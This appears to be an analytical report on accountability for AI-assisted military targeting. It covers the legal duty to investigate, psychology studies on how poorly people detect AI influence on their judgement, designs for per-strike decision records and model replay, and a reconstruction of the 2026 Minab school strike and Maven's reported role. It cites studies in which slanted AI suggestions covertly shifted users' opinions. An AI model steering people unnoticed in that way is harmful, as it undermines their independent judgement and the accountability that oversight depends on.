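According to the ICTY trial judges, a superior who learns that subordinates may have committed crimes must at least investigate or have someone else investigate, and must report to the competent authorities if the superior has no power to punish. In May 1992, the parties to the Bosnian war also agreed to open an enquiry promptly when informed of an alleged violation, and to pursue it conscientiously.

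An investigator can carry out this duty only if evidence survives. After a strike on the warehouse, the investigator would need to know whether the screen showed the aid agency's notice, because that could determine whether the officer was reckless or blameless. If the software has since changed and nobody saved the old display, even a conscientious investigator may be unable to find out. The duty to investigate is therefore a strong legal reason to keep a decision record, although it does not establish what the record should contain.

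### Is a human decision with reasonable grounds enough?

Many military lawyers think the law requires only that a person make the decision on reasonable grounds, whatever tools helped. In their view, a commander doesn't need to understand how a neural network works any more than how a radar works, but should know what data the system uses and where it tends to fail. Some go further and argue that the analysis Article 57 requires doesn't have to be done by a human.

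The ICRC disagrees with that last claim. It holds that people must make the legal determinations, including whether civilian harm would be excessive, and that technical indicators cannot replace their judgement. It accepts that software can inform the decision, but says that relying on a single system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the law. In *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl finds textual support for a human decision-maker in Article 57's phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The drafters probably assumed that only people would decide, and the phrase is better evidence of that assumption than of an intent to prohibit machines from deciding.

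Greipl also criticises the law for assuming that a perfectly rational person fully controls a neutral tool. A system that identifies threats from the way people walk, for example, might flag a disabled civilian whose gait was not in its training data. An officer who already expects enemies in the area may see nothing wrong with the alert.

Dorsey and Bo (2025) give a similar warning, based on the reported Israeli systems, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. They argue that such software now identifies, selects and nominates targets, and can therefore limit or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. Final human approval may then come too late to supply the judgement the law assumes.

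Dorsey is particularly concerned about how numbers affect proportionality judgements. Software that estimates deaths quickly can lead officers to treat the threshold for higher approval, known as the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", as the legal test. It can also cause anchoring, in which a first figure pulls later judgements towards it. If the system predicts two deaths at the warehouse and a family of six is then reported next door, an anchored commander might raise the estimate to four instead of eight.

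Dorsey identifies a risk but does not measure how often it occurs. An estimate can also make a commander consider harm he or she would otherwise have ignored.

The military lawyers are largely right about when a single strike is lawful, but their view justifies less reliance on opaque advice than it first appears to. A score provides reasonable grounds only if the commander has good reason to think it reliable in present conditions. The required certainty may also vary. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough". If they are right, a score of 0.87 might be sufficient for an isolated warehouse and insufficient for a block of flats, so when software nominates every target scoring above 0.70, passing that cutoff does not settle whether a strike is lawful.

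Comparing commanders with their peers is also risky. If nearly every officer comes to accept such scores without checking them, a court may begin to treat that as reasonable. Judges could avoid this by asking what a careful commander would do, even if few officers were careful.

### Rules for software that only advises

The general duties apply whatever tools a commander uses, but most specific rules and negotiations concern autonomous weapons. UN talks on conventional weapons have covered lethal autonomous weapons since 2013, and Dorsey cites a November 2024 draft that defines them as systems able to identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. Maven and Lavender fall outside this definition if, as their users say, a person approves the attack.

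The main American policy draws a similar line. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover decision-support systems, so it does not apply to a system that nominates hundreds of targets for hurried approval.

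The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader and covers decision support. States that endorse it say they should train users to understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also say their own defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data sources and documentation behind military AI. The declaration is not legally binding, and an audit of how developers built a system would not show what an officer saw before a particular strike.

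Newer texts have not filled the gap. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI in general, which sets no binding rules for targeting software. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. This may improve testing before deployment, but assessing models is a different task from recording individual decisions.

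Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. Under their proposal, one named person would be accountable for each engagement, people would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the software would undergo the same legal review as new weapons. The Pentagon would also have to preserve logs and the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning can omit what actually influenced a recommendation. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Political Declaration currently requires armed forces to keep a decision record for each strike that software helped to plan.

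## What can testimony and system logs establish about a past decision?

If nobody kept a decision record, an investigator who wants to know why an officer approved a strike has to rely mainly on asking the officer. The officer may lie, and investigators are used to that, but an honest mistake about what led to the approval is harder to deal with. A log does not have this problem, but it records only what happened on a screen, so someone still has to infer how the officer interpreted it.

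### Honest mistakes about one's own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked.

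In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled how often they gave related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. At least half of those answers therefore depended on the word pairs. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

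Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice largely by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would. On this account, people are right when the real influence was both noticeable and plausible. An officer who saw a launcher in a yard will probably mention it, but is much less likely to mention that the warehouse was at the top of the target list. Suppose 40 out of 100 officers approve a strike when the warehouse is tenth on the list, and 60 out of 100 approve when it is first. Position then accounts for at least 20 of the 60 approvals, but all 60 officers can cite the lorries at the warehouse, so interviews may never identify which approvals depended on position.

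Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their results do not show how often people are wrong in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reply from philosophy, argues that the stockings experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they were aware of making it. A shopper who says she compared the knit may well have compared it. An officer can likewise be right about having considered the clinic next door but wrong about what decided the matter. Testimony is therefore better evidence of what an officer considered than of which consideration was decisive.

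People can even explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people chose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting suspicions they voiced afterwards. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the rejected face had. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jams and teas, where shoppers detected no more than a third of swaps.

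A strike decision matters far more than a choice of jam, and an officer would presumably notice if an investigator mixed up an approval and a refusal. The case file is probably the greater danger, because investigators often show it to witnesses to jog their memory. If staff have added a clearer photograph since the strike, the officer may sincerely cite it as a reason for the approval, even though it wasn't on the screen at the time. It is safer to take the officer's account first and then show only a saved copy of the original screen.

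### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight bias*, an introductory article, describes the standard test, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced in 1975. Students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. The researchers told each of four groups that a different outcome had really happened, and told a fifth group nothing. People who believe they know the outcome tend to give it a higher probability than people who were told nothing.

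A later experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found average estimates of about 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight. Attempts to replicate the well-known original result have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, including one from 2025. People may be able to correct for the bias. In the later experiment, participants who first gave hindsight estimates lowered them from 59% to 49% when researchers asked for foresight estimates.

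Hindsight can lead an investigator who knows that a strike killed a family to think the warning signs were obvious. It can also lead the officer to remember doubts that he or she never had, which may make a negligent officer look legally reckless. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the bias as a failure to realise how far an event has changed one's perception, so even a sincere person can be affected. A note written before the strike is therefore much better evidence of what the officer expected than a later memory.

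### Do people notice that an AI changed their minds?

Experiments with AI advice have mostly found the same weakness in self-reports. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it changed both what they wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

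Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports on a larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues that asked whether people notice this. The study had 2,582 people write short essays, many with software that suggested slanted phrases as they typed. In the first experiment, the opinions of those who used the software ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the software had influenced them. In the second experiment, neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift. An investigator who found no AI-written text in an officer's notes could therefore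 be wrong to conclude that the software had no influence.

People who notice an AI's influence may still be swayed by it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), some participants realised that an AI was using their personal information in its arguments, but their rankings still moved. An officer who says "I knew it was pushing me towards a strike" has therefore not shown that the AI didn't influence the decision.

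Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, measured influence directly. Their 278 participants rated four products from Amazon after seeing the product description, again after seeing either an AI summary or customer reviews, and again after seeing the other. The changes between ratings showed how much each source had influenced them. Participants said they preferred the reviews and often underestimated the effect of the summaries. The source they saw first tended to anchor their judgement, and only the customer reviews could displace an existing anchor.

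Shopping is very different from targeting. The closest study of professionals is *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. AI suggestions shifted the doses by about the same amount with or without an explanation. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

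Statements of confidence are weak evidence too. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) designed questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped saying they did not know. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. If an officer says "I was certain", that may therefore be a better sign that the officer had seen an AI score than that the evidence was good.

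### Asking soon, and about particular things

Defenders of testimony reply that these studies mostly ask vague questions or look for hidden influences, and that experts can give useful reports if someone questions them promptly about specific cues. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the participants' choices.

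| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and calculated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Participants who correctly reported their whole method of choosing | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Decision scientists who read a description of the homes task expected an average correlation of only 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match. People also reported their own weights more accurately than observers estimated them, even though the observers had seen all their choices and were paid for accuracy. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people have little more to go on than an outsider does.

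The conditions favoured accurate answers, however. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, labelled the attributes on the screen, and asked the questions straight afterwards. No participant was making a professional decision. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits Morris and colleagues measured predicted it. An investigator therefore can't assume that a thoughtful or experienced officer is a better witness.

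Still, the results suggest how to interview the person who gave the approval. The investigator should do it within hours if possible, ideally before anyone knows who was in the building, and ask separately about each item on the display (the lorries, the radio emissions and the old label). "How much did the label matter?" is a better question than "Why did you approve it?"

An investigator may also find it useful to ask an officer about one item that could not have affected the decision. Nisbett and Wilson recount a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint. Some people had also seen a useless hint, and all of them credited that one instead. If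 an officer says that a photograph strongly influenced the decision when it was never on the screen, the investigator has reason to doubt the rest of the account.

### A decision record for one warehouse

With a good record, less depends on memory. Suppose an officer opened the nomination of the warehouse at 14:06, was prompted for their own view before seeing the system's score, and approved a strike at 14:10. A full decision record might contain the following.

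| Field | Entry | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data snapshot | Traffic data from last week, a label six years old, an aid agency's notice from two days ago | What the system held, and how old it was | Whether the data were true, and whether the officer knew their age |
| Model version | Version number, settings, nomination threshold of 0.70 | Which software gave the advice | Why it gave that score |
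| Prior judgement | "60% likely to hold ammunition" | What the officer was willing to state before seeing the score | How carefully the officer had formed that view |
| Advice and alternatives shown | Score of 0.87; strike tonight ranked first; watching for two more nights ranked fourth, further down the page | What the officer could have seen | Whether the officer scrolled down or read it |
| Screens opened | Drone footage, 35 seconds; page of sources, never | The longest time the officer could have spent on each at that terminal | Where the officer was looking, and what colleagues said |
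| Warnings dismissed | "This label is six years old", closed after two seconds | That the warning appeared and someone closed it | Whether the officer took it in |
| Reason at approval | "80% likely. Night traffic and radio emissions" | What the officer put forward at the time | Whether this was the real reason |

The snapshot has to be a copy of the database entry. If the record only links to the entry, and a clerk corrects the label the next morning, investigators will see the corrected version. The entry's date matters most when an old entry may have caused the mistake, as reportedly happened before the strike on the school in Minab.

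Records of screens and warnings are better for disproving an officer's account than for proving it. If the log shows that an officer spent only 35 seconds at a terminal, the officer cannot have watched all of a 40-minute clip there. But the officer might have seen the footage on a wall screen or heard an analyst describe it over the telephone. The log may also clear an officer of ignoring an aid agency's notice, by showing that the notice was in the database but never reached the display.

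A log showing that a window was open for four minutes does not establish that the officer spent four minutes thinking, and eye tracking would not establish it either. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, fitted 19 intensive-care doctors with eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. But how often they looked had no clear relationship with how far they followed the advice, although a study of only 19 doctors could have missed one. A log of open windows is a much cruder measure than eye tracking, since it keeps counting when the officer is away from the screen.

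The prior judgement is probably the most valuable field, because nobody can recover it later. The eye-tracking study recorded each doctor's dose before and after the AI's advice, and calculated influence as

influence = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A result of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. The officer moved from 60% to 80% after seeing a score of 87%, so the influence is 20/27, or about 0.74. Some of that movement may have come from the 35 seconds of footage. The figure also reflects only the officer's estimate of what was in the warehouse, so it does not show whether the officer weighed the risk to people nearby.

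If the officer had started at 87%, the formula would have required dividing by zero. Even then, the advice could have mattered by persuading the officer that opening the footage was unnecessary. The first estimate is also not wholly free of the system's influence, because a warehouse appears on the list only if the software has already scored it above 0.70.

Officers' prior judgements are more useful to investigators when a headquarters has hundreds of them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed, so nearly all the changes were responses to the AI. A headquarters could calculate the same two figures for its officers. Investigators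 would have reason to question an officer who switched to the system's answer in every disagreement, even if no single switch looked unreasonable.

### Rerunning the machine

Engineers can replay the advice using the saved system and data. They first run everything unchanged, and if the system again gives 0.87, the snapshot is probably complete. They then remove one item and run it again. With the invented scores used earlier, the system would still have nominated the warehouse without the old label, but not without the traffic data. If the aid agency's notice never reached the model, engineers can also add it and see whether the score falls below the threshold.

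These tests show what the software would have advised, but the officer may have decided on a different basis. Perhaps the words "military storage" on the screen settled the matter, and the officer would have refused a strike without them, whatever the score. Or perhaps the officer trusted a colleague's opinion and would have approved a strike with no score at all. The item with the most effect on the software's output may have been the least important to the officer. Asking the officer to decide again would not settle this, because the officer now knows what was inside.

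Investigators could instead show the saved file to other officers who do not know the outcome, including the label for only half of them. If 80% approve with the label and 50% without it, the label affects officers in general. That would help a court decide what a reasonable commander might have done, but it would not show whether the officer in question would have approved without the label.

Replay also becomes harder when the advice comes from a language model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose engineers run the saved model 100 times on the saved reports and it recommends a strike 75 times. When they remove the old label and run it another 100 times, it recommends a strike 40 times. Between 35 and 60 of the 75 recommendations must then have depended on the label, so the chance that the label made the difference to the one recommendation the officer received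 is between 47% and 80%. Saving the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, can narrow this range by letting engineers repeat the original run, but even then large models do not always reproduce their output exactly.

None of this is possible without the old model. Developers retrain models often, and a commercial supplier may withdraw a version that the armed force never had a copy of. A newer version that scores the warehouse at 0.40 shows only that the two versions differ. The record therefore has to preserve the model itself, not just its version number, along with its settings and instructions, or guarantee access to them.

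The data may also be stored in several places. One unit may hold the drone footage and another the radio intercepts, while a third system stores the chat messages and deletes them after 30 days. If the footage clock runs three minutes behind the approval log's clock, investigators may conclude that a family arrived before the approval when it arrived after.

Advice can also change several times before a strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine an analyst who asks a system for new options because a target is about to move. The system proposes a weapon that is already in the area but has a larger blast radius, and revises its estimate of civilian harm. A record of only the final plan would not show the earlier option with the smaller blast radius, or the trade-off between the risk to civilians and the risk that the target escapes. Even if the log preserved the model's written reasoning at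 each step, that reasoning might leave out what had influenced the advice.

### Reasons written for the file

The simplest way to find out why an officer approved a strike is to require the officer to type a reason at the time. Hindsight can't alter this record, but an officer who expects lawyers to read it will write what the lawyers want to see, and one with 50 nominations in a shift may paste in the same sentence 50 times.

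Identical entries are useful evidence because they suggest that nobody was using the box to think. Varied entries used to be a better sign of thought, but a language model can now write 50 different ones in seconds. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies how writers' use of AI may change what readers think of them and their opinions. If a hesitant officer's AI assistant turned "probably ammo, not sure about lorries" into a fluent paragraph, an investigator reading it a year later may think the officer was confident.

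The autocomplete experiments suggest that the writing assistant may also change the officer's opinion while the officer is writing it down. If the same model nominated the warehouse and drafted the reason for striking it, agreement between the nomination and the reason proves very little about the officer's own thinking. A headquarters could at least switch off suggestions in the box where the officer records the reason, or save the officer's own words alongside the final text.

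Written reasons can also expose honest officers to prosecution. Suppose two officers approve the same strike. One writes, "Lorries may belong to an aid agency, but accept the risk." The other writes, "Consistent with ammunition storage." If the strike kills aid workers, prosecutors can use the first note as evidence of recklessness, although the officer who wrote it may have deliberated more than the other. Officers will quickly notice this and write more confident notes. Armed forces could limit the use of these notes in disciplinary cases to encourage candour, but victims might reasonably object to a rule that protects an officer who knew the risk. It may be better to ask every officer for the strongest evidence against the strike, so that writing down a doubt becomes routine and leaving the answer blank looks careless.

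### The double black box

Even an excellent record can't help people who are not allowed to read it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in a 2025 book that classified uses of AI create a "double black box". *The Double Black Box*, Deeks's summary of the argument in Just Security, describes national security decisions as one black box, because they are secret, Congress has too few staff and too little expertise to examine them, and courts mostly defer to the executive. AI systems whose workings even their programmers cannot follow are a second black box inside the first. As a result, outsiders struggle to find out what officials decided, and the officials cannot fully understand how they reached the decision.

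*Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) identifies the central question of the book it reviews as how to hold the executive branch accountable. Secrecy and opacity can reinforce each other. In a lecture reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), Deeks warned that the government may be able to avoid justifying its decisions both because they are classified and because nobody can explain the AI.

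Officials who cannot explain a neural network can still disclose the date of the label, the warning on the screen and the number of seconds before someone closed it. An inspector general with a security clearance could read all of this without understanding the model. A decision record therefore avoids much of the problem of the model's opacity, but the armed force still controls who can see the record.

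Deeks proposes several ways to weaken that control. Congress could pass a law on high-risk AI modelled on the one for covert action, require regular reports, or set up a joint committee with permanent expert staff. Government lawyers could review risky systems before anyone uses them. Deeks also suggests less obvious checks, such as allied governments and technology companies, which sometimes know what is being kept secret and have something the government needs. Handrinos quotes Deeks as saying that "none of them is perfect".

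Some of these checks suit the approval of a new system better than an inquiry into one strike. The technology company that supplied a model may be the only party able to rerun an old version, but if the rerun could show that the software was at fault, the company has a reason to say that the version no longer exists. An ally may also have shared the intelligence behind the strike and want to keep it secret.

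Armed forces could make tampering harder without publishing anything. On the day of the strike, they could lodge a digital fingerprint of each record with a court or an inspector general. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the record. Investigators could later confirm that the record was the original, though not that its entries were true or complete. The family of someone killed in the warehouse would still have to rely on an official's summary, unless a court or the government let them see more.

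## What has been reconstructed about the Minab school strike?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab during lessons. They were two American Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars (2026) counts at least two, while Associated Press (2026), which reconstructed the attack from videos, open sources and interviews, refers to at least one.

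Counts of the dead also differ. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of named dead at 157, after researchers spent months checking identities. The dead were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. Earlier Iranian figures were higher. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that at least 175 people had died, and Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives state media figures of 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in total. The list of names is the best evidence for a minimum death toll, though it could be incomplete.

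American forces almost certainly fired the missiles. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The New York Times reported the same preliminary finding six days later. It also had evidence that did not depend on officials. It verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door, and only the US uses Tomahawks in this war. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in July suggested that pictures of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated".

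It is harder to establish why the school was on a target list. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials describing documents that the Pentagon has not published.

### A school on an old base

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy, and American databases still listed it that way in February. Satellite images show roughly when it was separated from the base. The New York Times found that a fence stood between them by 2016. The watchtowers had gone, three public entrances had opened, and someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt and the walls blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and finds a play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. This is the most secure part of the reconstruction because other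 people can check the images.

At least one American analyst reportedly noticed the changes. In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article summarising the investigation, reports that the analyst spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits the Los Angeles Times with much the same account. CNN's sources had described something similar in July. One of them said another surveillance system had detected the new layout but the information did not reach the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report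 reveals* (2026).

These may all describe a single note, which is not public. Several outlets have also repeated Bloomberg's findings, for example in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). This is again circular reporting, which can make the findings look better confirmed than they are.

The outdated label then reached US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had sent data on the building with a code marking it as a military target, and that CENTCOM officers used the data to create the strike coordinates. When such data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against current satellite imagery from another agency. In March the investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so, or whether the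 DIA had newer information. The DIA had historically paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy. Vetting is also optional under American doctrine, and a naval base that had been in the files for years may not have seemed to need it.

### Warnings, reviewers and approval

According to Cohen, senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes that included the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and called for staff to re-verify old intelligence. The only evidence is statements from three anonymous sources. The Pentagon told CNN only that its investigation was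 continuing.

The wording of the warnings matters, but nobody has published it. A warning beside the Minab entry that its data were ten years old would have given the commander a specific reason to look at a new photograph, whereas a general warning that many Iranian entries needed checking would have been much easier to dismiss, because acting on it could have meant delaying hundreds of strikes.

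Specialists in civilian harm might have caught the mistake, but reportedly none reviewed the site. Erfan reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such staff across the Pentagon by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten to one. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Working around the clock, one person would have had 86 seconds to review each of 1,000 targets, and a team of ten would have had about 14 minutes. Staff would normally do this work before a war starts, so these figures give only a sense of scale. But they suggest that even the old team would have had to choose which targets to examine, and it might not have chosen a supposed naval base.

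*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, describes one more opportunity for human review. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers would have looked over the targets, and if anything seemed odd, they could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked for this at Minab. They were mostly explaining how American targeting usually works, so their account is weak evidence that any reviewer opened the entry.

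People approved the strike, on every account. Their names, and what they had in front of them, are not public.

### What Maven contributed

Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, was central to the campaign. Klare cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Pentagon's figures show an average of about 324 targets a day over the next 37 days, less than a third of the opening pace. So the missiles hit the school during the most hurried part of the campaign.

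No public account establishes that Maven recommended the school. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but does not say that the school or the base was one of them. Officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti thinks the base probably came from a list that CENTCOM compiled over decades. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials reportedly added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack, and it is unclear whether the school was among them.

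An old target could still have passed through Maven. The software might have moved the base up a ranked list or matched it with a missile without having proposed it as a target. Either step could have made the base look newly approved, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the time staff needed to build and vet lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. The best-supported claim about Maven is Erfan's, that the system did not flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site, although some CENTCOM personnel had expected it to. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

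If the officials are right, this resembles the omission errors in the experiments on automation bias. But the computer aid in those experiments was supposed to give warnings, whereas CENTCOM's staff may have relied on Maven for a check it was never built to perform. Palantir's account of what it sold could therefore be accurate even if the staff misunderstood what Maven did.

CNN's sources said commanders bypassed warnings, but Bloomberg's said staff were waiting for a warning that never came. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one system and the staff worked in another, or if senior officers had dismissed a general alert before anyone opened the entry for the base. Saved copies of the screens would probably settle this quickly.

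### Three readings of the same strike

| Reading | Who supports it | What it does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| People were to blame, not AI | Albergotti's sources, mainly former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Whether anyone at CENTCOM asked for a computer check of the images |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven, among other failures | Officials in the Pentagon's inquiry, as relayed by Erfan | What Maven displayed about the site, and to whom |
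| There are reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime | The UN fact-finding mission on Iran, as quoted by Crust News | Which individuals knew what |

The first two are less opposed than their headlines suggest. If staff expected Maven to make a check that it did not make, they made a human error about what the system would do. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but the article lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as the reliance on Maven. In March, early in the investigation, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but they may have meant only that no model had mistaken the school for a base.

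Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because it can compare more images and read more public information than analysts can. Even a scan of Iranian business listings had turned up the school. This is plausible, although "subtle" seems the wrong word for satellite changes that included a new sports field. The argument shows what the right software could have found if someone had used it to check the site. The software in use at CENTCOM apparently led some users to believe that this check had already been done.

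In September the UN mission concluded that the building was clearly recognisable as a school, and that leaving the database out of date "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made a narrower claim in March, that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That claim is easier to support, since the United States could have checked a fixed building against existing images.

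A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. The bypassed warnings are the strongest public evidence of this, because a commander who knows that the data are old and strikes anyway has accepted some risk. But a commander can know that a list contains old entries without knowing that one building on it may be full of children. The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than the one a criminal court needs for a conviction, and the mission reported while the Pentagon's file was still secret. Its finding justifies a criminal investigation, but whether anyone was reckless depends mainly on what the warnings said and who read them.

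Hegseth alleged at a briefing in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. The preliminary findings describe a mistake about what the building was, so his allegation doesn't seem to explain why officers chose it.

### The missing review and the unpublished report

The American military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target, and for Minab analysts completed them within a week. In the third, usually the DIA's job, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July and that skipping it after such a notable strike was unprecedented. They linked the delay to events a year earlier, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities and the agency's director later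 lost his job.

A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run together. One of CNN's sources disagreed. The official has a point about independence, since the DIA supplied the faulty label and would have been reviewing its own work. But the DIA could have given evidence without judging who was at fault.

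A general from outside CENTCOM led the independent investigation. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike. The general submitted a first version in April, and CENTCOM has held it since. Only a handful of officers could read the interviews, according to Cohen's sources, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further study.

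Congress has had little success getting the report. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. In June, senators added a clause to the draft defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). About two dozen Democratic senators asked again in July for an unclassified account.

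On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect the report after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. According to Crust News, Bloomberg also found that the report had been almost finished for months. On 26 November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released it.

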